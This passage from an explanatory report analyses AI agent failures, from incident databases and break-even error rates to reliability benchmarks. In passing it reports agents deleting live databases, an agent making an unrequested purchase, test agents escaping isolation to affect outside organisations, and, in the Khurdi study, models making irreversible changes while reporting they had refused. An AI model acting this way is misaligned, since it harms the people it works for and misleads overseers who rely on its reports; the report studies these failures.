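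New laws will not fill this gap soon. Booth notes that the EU's AI Act and a California law require developers to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents to the authorities. Records of near misses and small losses would still depend on press coverage. Simon Mylius, a researcher on the MIT tracker, is helping to develop a framework that borrows methods from disease surveillance, where officials also must infer trends from incomplete reports.

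### ChatSee's 62% rise in execution failures

A claim by the vendor ChatSee seems to answer the question directly. Ellison (2026), in *Enterprise AI Failure Modes Have Shifted. Hallucinations Are No Longer the Problem*, reports that ChatSee analysed more than 10,000 failures of business AI systems between 2023 and 2026 and found that failures in carrying out actions had risen 62% since the second quarter of 2024. Problems with resolving a request or passing it to a person accounted for 31.1% of failures, and invented information for less than 10%. The outlet, Forkast, calls Ellison one of its "minds", which suggests that an AI system wrote the article.

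The 62% is measured against the earlier level of execution failures, not against other kinds of failure. The article does not specify whether the number of these failures or their share of the total rose, and the two would mean different things.

If the number of execution failures rose by 62% while the number of actions tripled, failures per action fell by 46%. If execution failures instead rose by 62% as a share of all failures, there may have been no additional execution failures. Suppose 10 of 100 failures were execution failures, and better models then eliminated 38 of the others. The same 10 would be about 16% of the remaining 62, so their share would have risen by roughly 61%.

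ChatSee's figures can show which failures it now finds most often in the systems it observes, provided that its methods and mix of systems have stayed much the same. More failures in carrying out actions would fit a move from chatbots to agents, since chatbots that take no actions can't fail in this way. Without the number of tasks, the figures can't show whether agents have become less reliable or whether autonomous systems fail more often than advisory ones.

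The low share of invented information also depends on how ChatSee classifies failures. If an agent invents a customer number and then refunds the wrong person, an analyst could call this either an invention or an execution failure. Ellison concludes that companies should spend less on accuracy and more on controls over execution. That may be good advice for some of them, but a failure type's share of the total doesn't measure how much harm it does, and a single invented fact can do more harm than a hundred failed handovers.

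### Failed tests that became real incidents

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were testing had affected outside organisations. A failed test normally does little harm, because the agent works in an isolated environment and the developer learns about a weakness before customers encounter it. In these cases the isolation failed, so the tests caused real incidents at those organisations.

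These incidents did not come from customer use, so dividing them by the number of tasks that customers gave the same models would produce a meaningless rate. Developers deliberately give agents under test difficult or dangerous tasks, so a high failure rate in these tests is also weak evidence about ordinary use. But the harm to an outside organisation is just as real, and a total that covered only customer use would exclude it.

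Databases do not always separate incidents that occur during evaluations from those that occur in ordinary use. Atherton's group for agents and cybersecurity includes both. Several notable agent cases from late July 2026 came too late for the summer list and will appear in the next one. If that list shows a jump in agent incidents, some of the increase may reflect how developers run their tests rather than how their products behave.

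Wang and colleagues copied the databases before these disclosures. They excluded research findings that involved no deployed system, so anyone who repeats the study will have to decide whether an agent under test counts as deployed. A separate category for incidents during testing would avoid the problem. Dividing the number of those incidents by the number of test runs could also show whether developers are getting better at isolating their tests.

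## What raised and what lowered the cost of a failure

Comparing the seven cases factor by factor can narrow down what makes a failure more harmful, although incident counts can't establish whether autonomy does. Where nobody measured a factor, the table gives a judgement of "low" or "high". The last column compares each system with an advisory version, which for Knight Capital's order router is hypothetical.

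| Case | Error | Execution probability | Severity | Reversibility | Who bore the harm | What changes most when the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated trading | Orders no customer had placed | High | $461.1 million | Low | Knight and its shareholders | Severity, because losses grow until someone stops the system |
| Driving | Missed or misread road users | Low with an attentive driver, high without one | Up to death | None after a death | Occupants and other road users | Execution probability |
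| Customer service and shopping | Invented policies, unwanted purchases | High when customers can't check | Mostly low ($31.43 for Operator's purchase) | High for card payments, low for cryptocurrency | Customers, sellers and the companies | Execution probability |
| Code suggestions | Security flaws | Low with careful review, high if the user can't read code | Low until an attacker finds the flaw | High before an attack, low after it | People whose data the app holds | Execution probability |
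| Coding agents | Deletion of live data | High if the credentials allow it | High | High with a delay or separate backup, otherwise low | The company and its customers | Reversibility |
| Human approval | Wrong denials, diagnoses and citations | About 0.55 to 0.8 in one radiology experiment, unknown at the insurers | Low for small bills, high for lost care | High for money, low for health | Patients and clients | Very little, if people approve without checking |
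| Medicine | Missed disease, wrong doses | High unless a person or another test intervenes | Low for acne cream, high for insulin | High if the next check comes in time | Patients | Execution probability |

Many of the people harmed had no say in what the system was allowed to do. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe that losses caused by agents are still not clearly assigned, priced or transferred to others. A deployer that doesn't pay for its system's errors has less reason to reduce them.

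### Autonomy, permissions and the chance to undo

Autonomy is the simplest explanation for harmful failures, because more errors take effect when nobody has to approve the system's actions. When Operator misread an internet price, its user lost only the time it took to check, but its unrequested purchase cost him money.

Driverless cars and the automated eye test count against this explanation. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, with nobody at the wheel to correct errors. The eye test got more young people with diabetes examined than referrals did. Both results show that other improvements can outweigh the loss of a human check. They don't show that autonomy makes an error less likely to take effect, because neither study compared the system with an advisory version of itself.

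Advice has also done serious harm, as it did when an Amazon engineer followed an AI tool's outdated guidance.

Permissions explain the deleted databases better, since a narrower token could have stopped the PocketOS agent without reducing its autonomy. But Air Canada's chatbot had no permission to book or pay for anything, and Cigna's software could not sign a denial. In both cases, people did what the system could not. Driverless cars are the opposite counterexample, since their software fully controls a vehicle and still has a good record.

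The third explanation is that people lost the chance to undo the error, and its evidence comes closest to a like-for-like comparison. Railway's customers could reverse a deletion made on the dashboard but not the same deletion made through the API. Exchanges cancelled or repriced many of Goldman's mistaken trades but few of Knight's. Autonomy doesn't explain that difference, because both firms' systems traded automatically. Reversibility can't explain the driverless record, because a death is permanent whether the car was driving or only giving warnings. An error that is easy to reverse in principle can also last a long time, as in the Air Canada refund case.

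Each explanation concerns a different factor in the formula for expected harm, and all three applied at Knight and PocketOS. But these cases attracted attention because of what went wrong, so they can't show which factor matters most on average.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments into four risk tiers, largely by whether people can recover from a failure. It puts healthcare in the highest tier, for irreversible harm, and code deployment one tier lower. Whole sectors are too broad to rate this way. A missed case of early eye disease usually leaves time for another test, while a deleted database with no backup may be gone for good. Rating each action the system can take would be more useful. Bilal and colleagues come closer to this by attaching execution budgets and rollback duties to their permission-based levels, although their scheme is an untested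 proposal.

### How far the error rate must fall

A company that gives a system more autonomy can compensate by making errors rarer. If *e* is the error rate and *c* is the consequence per failure, the expected harm per task is *e* × *c*. Suppose autonomy multiplies the consequence per failure by *k*. Harm per task then stays the same if:

**new error rate × *k* × *c* = old error rate × *c***

Dividing both sides by *k* × *c* gives the break-even rule:

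**new error rate = old error rate / *k***

In the invented example from the first section, the cost per failure rises from $24 to $525, so *k* is about 21.9. To keep the total cost of failures the same, an error rate of 1% must fall to about 0.046%, or from 100 wrong tasks in 10,000 to fewer than five. The next table shows how this requirement changes with better backups or less careful staff.

| Situation | Advisory consequence | Autonomous consequence | *k* | Break-even error rate |
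|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $24 | $525 | 21.9 | 0.046% |
| Autonomous system whose errors staff can always undo | $24 | $50 | 2.1 | 0.48% |
| Advisory staff who act on nine errors in ten | $216 | $525 | 2.4 | 0.41% |

Good backups relax the requirement more than tenfold, and a company may find it easier to arrange them than to get a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Careless reviewers also relax it, but only because the advisory system was already doing nine times as much harm with them.

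The rule keeps harm per task constant, but total harm still rises with the number of tasks. If the company also gives the system ten times as many tasks, the error rate has to fall another tenfold, to 0.0046%, to keep total harm unchanged. The rule also leaves out benefits, so a company might reasonably accept somewhat more harm if autonomy saves enough work.

### Errors over long tasks

An agent that works alone may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that it completes 50 steps without an error is:

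**0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605**

It makes at least one error in about 40% of such tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the chance of an error-free run falls below 50% at 69 steps.

This makes the break-even rule far harder to meet. To keep errors to 1% of 50-step tasks, the agent can make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps. To keep them to 0.046%, it can make only about one in 110,000.

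#### Why the steps are not independent

Errors can cluster in certain runs, because an agent that misunderstands a request may get many later steps wrong for the same reason, and because some tasks are harder than others. If an agent averages 99% accuracy per step, the share of 50-step runs without an error can be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors occur in the same 1% of runs.

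It is still uncertain whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that a constant failure rate for each minute a human would need for the task could explain how success falls with task length. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord has since concluded that the failure rate probably declines during a task.

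That paper argues that the usual data can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks have no risk of error and the other half have a constant 2% risk per step. The average risk starts at 1%. By the fiftieth step, most of the runs still free of errors are on easy tasks, so the average has fallen to about 0.5%, even though the risk within each task hasn't changed. Running the same task many times can show which explanation is right.

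#### What recovery changes

An error partway through a task doesn't always make the task fail. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models a run with three states: no error, an uncorrected error, and failure. The next table applies a simple version of this model to a 50-step task, using invented rates. Each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming a failure that the agent can't repair.

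| Chance per step of correcting an error | Ends without an error | Ends with an uncorrected error | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 13% | 26% |
| 10% | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| 50% | 94% | 2% | 4% |

Frequent correction cuts failures by more than four-fifths without making any single step more accurate. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Correction also doesn't help after an irreversible action, so asking for approval before those few actions is likely to do more good than asking at regular intervals.

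### Whether reliability has followed capability

Rising benchmark scores don't necessarily mean that agents are ready for more autonomy. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured four dimensions of reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, many of which require web browsing, and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*.

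| Dimension | What it covers | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Whether performance survives small changes and faults | Reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Asked it to rate its confidence afterwards |
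| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Had another model, GPT-4o, look for violations and rate them |

If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, the maximum. Giving constant failure a high score is sensible for a measure meant to be separate from ability, because a deployer can discover a task that always fails and withhold it from the agent, whereas occasional failures are harder to discover.

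Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on *τ-bench* and barely visible on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, though they were more accurate.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80%, and overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Even weak agents can be consistent and robust, so reliability scores start high and have less room to rise. Moving from 0.69 to 0.87 closes more than half the distance to a perfect score. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence because it comes from comparing newer models with their predecessors on one scale.

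Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring consistency separately from accuracy, because current agents are far from perfect and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. A separate measure might be unnecessary for a perfectly accurate agent, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

#### Severity apart from frequency

Rabanser and colleagues score safety with a formula much like the one for expected harm:

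**safety = 1 − share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations**

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The agents ranked fifth and sixth on the tracker would look equally safe if only frequency were measured, because both avoid violations in 96% of runs, but their average severities are 0.29 and 0.55.

The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. The severity scale can also hide one, because it gives the worst violation only four times the weight of a minor one, while real losses can differ by a factor of a million.

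More accurate models don't automatically commit less harmful violations. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and its counterpart, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give these results:

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Runs with a violation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Average severity of a violation | 0.625 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.968 | 0.962 |

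GPT-5.5, the newer model, failed about half as often, but its safety score did not improve. With only 26 tasks, the difference in violations is one or two runs, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is less safe. Across all 15 models, the most recent ones generally had fewer violations.

A model that reads the record of a run may also miss the damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured damage by checking the database itself for changes. In some runs, models from one family made an irreversible change but reported that they had refused to. A grader reading only the written record would have counted those runs as safe.

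Khurdi used 42 damaging events to confirm the main results, and no task caused damage on every run. The most capable model damaged data on only one task, in 16% of runs, so a tester would need to run that task 18 times for a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

#### Results for newer models

Models released after the Princeton study also complete some tasks only some of the time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each business task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs but completed only 47.5% of tasks on all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in fewer runs, 58.3%, but completed almost as many tasks every time, 46.9%. If each Claude Opus 5 run had an independent 66.5% chance of success, the model would complete only about 0.03% of tasks on all 20 attempts. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, which a deployer can look for.

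The best model also depends on whether anyone checks the result. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra on 36. But Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, and Opus 5.5 on only nine. A programmer who can compare several attempts might prefer Opus 5.5, while a company that lets the first attempt take effect unchecked might prefer Astra.

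Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents coped well with faulty tools and changed data formats, but they warned that their tests covered few of the problems agents meet in practice. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) supports that warning. When the researchers added hazards to tasks, the average success rate of the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. Repeated attempts recovered only part of the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks in one attempt, but 44% of the hazardous ones even when the best of four attempts was counted. An agent's success rate in a test without hazards may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in a live system.

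Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring more reliability as autonomy increases. They argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. This holds only if a person really checks the assistant's work.

### Failure targets in aviation and industry

Aviation certification aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. They also say that the strictest level of IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be less than 1 in 100,000. This is a simplification, because the standard sets different limits for systems that act on demand and those that run continuously.

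Both targets cover only dangerous failures, so comparing either one directly with an agent's 1% error rate would be misleading. Aviation tolerates minor failures much more often than catastrophic ones, which follows the break-even rule that more harmful failures have to be rarer. The developer of a coding agent could likewise set a far stricter limit on how often it deletes a database than on how often it misnames a file.

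Showing that an agent meets a strict limit takes a lot of testing. A developer would need about 300,000 independent tasks without a failure to be 95% confident that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000. The 26 *τ-bench* tasks, run five times each, give 130 runs. Even if an agent had completed all of them safely, its true failure rate could still be 2%.

Engineers can achieve very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of each part's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both will fail about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

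AI agents that check one another may share far more than 1% of their failures. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates understates the chance that they all fail at once. A permission check or a backup is more likely to fail independently of the agent than a second copy of the same model is.

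Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and current evidence. A change to the model, its instructions or its tools can invalidate earlier tests. Aviation has had decades to settle such definitions, but researchers have not yet agreed on them for AI agents, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge.

### Human error or no service as the baseline

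Aviation's standard may be too strict if the alternative to an AI system is a tired person or no service at all. In the invented example, the autonomous system makes errors in 1% of tasks at $525 each, an average of $5.25 per task. If employees would otherwise do the work alone and make equally costly errors in 2% of tasks, their errors would cost an average of $10.50 per task. The autonomous system would then halve the harm, and its break-even error rate would be 2% instead of 0.046%.

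The stricter figure applies only if the company could realistically have staff check the system's advice as carefully as in the original example. If nobody would otherwise do the task, the comparison has to include the harm of leaving it undone, as with the patients who never attended their eye referrals.

But a lower average can hide rare, correlated losses. Suppose a firm's employees make many small mistakes that cost it about $100,000 every year. An autonomous system has no small failures, but each year there is a 5% chance that a shared fault will cost $1 million. Its failures cost an average of $50,000 a year, half as much as the employees' mistakes. But if the firm can't survive a loss of more than $500,000, switching to the system gives it a 40% chance of going bankrupt within ten years.

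People can also make correlated mistakes, as when a whole department follows the same wrong manual. But they usually work more slowly than software, which gives someone more time to notice. A firm that replaces them with an autonomous system therefore needs to limit the worst loss as well as lower the average one, for example by capping total spending or by rolling the system out gradually so that a new fault reaches only a few customers.
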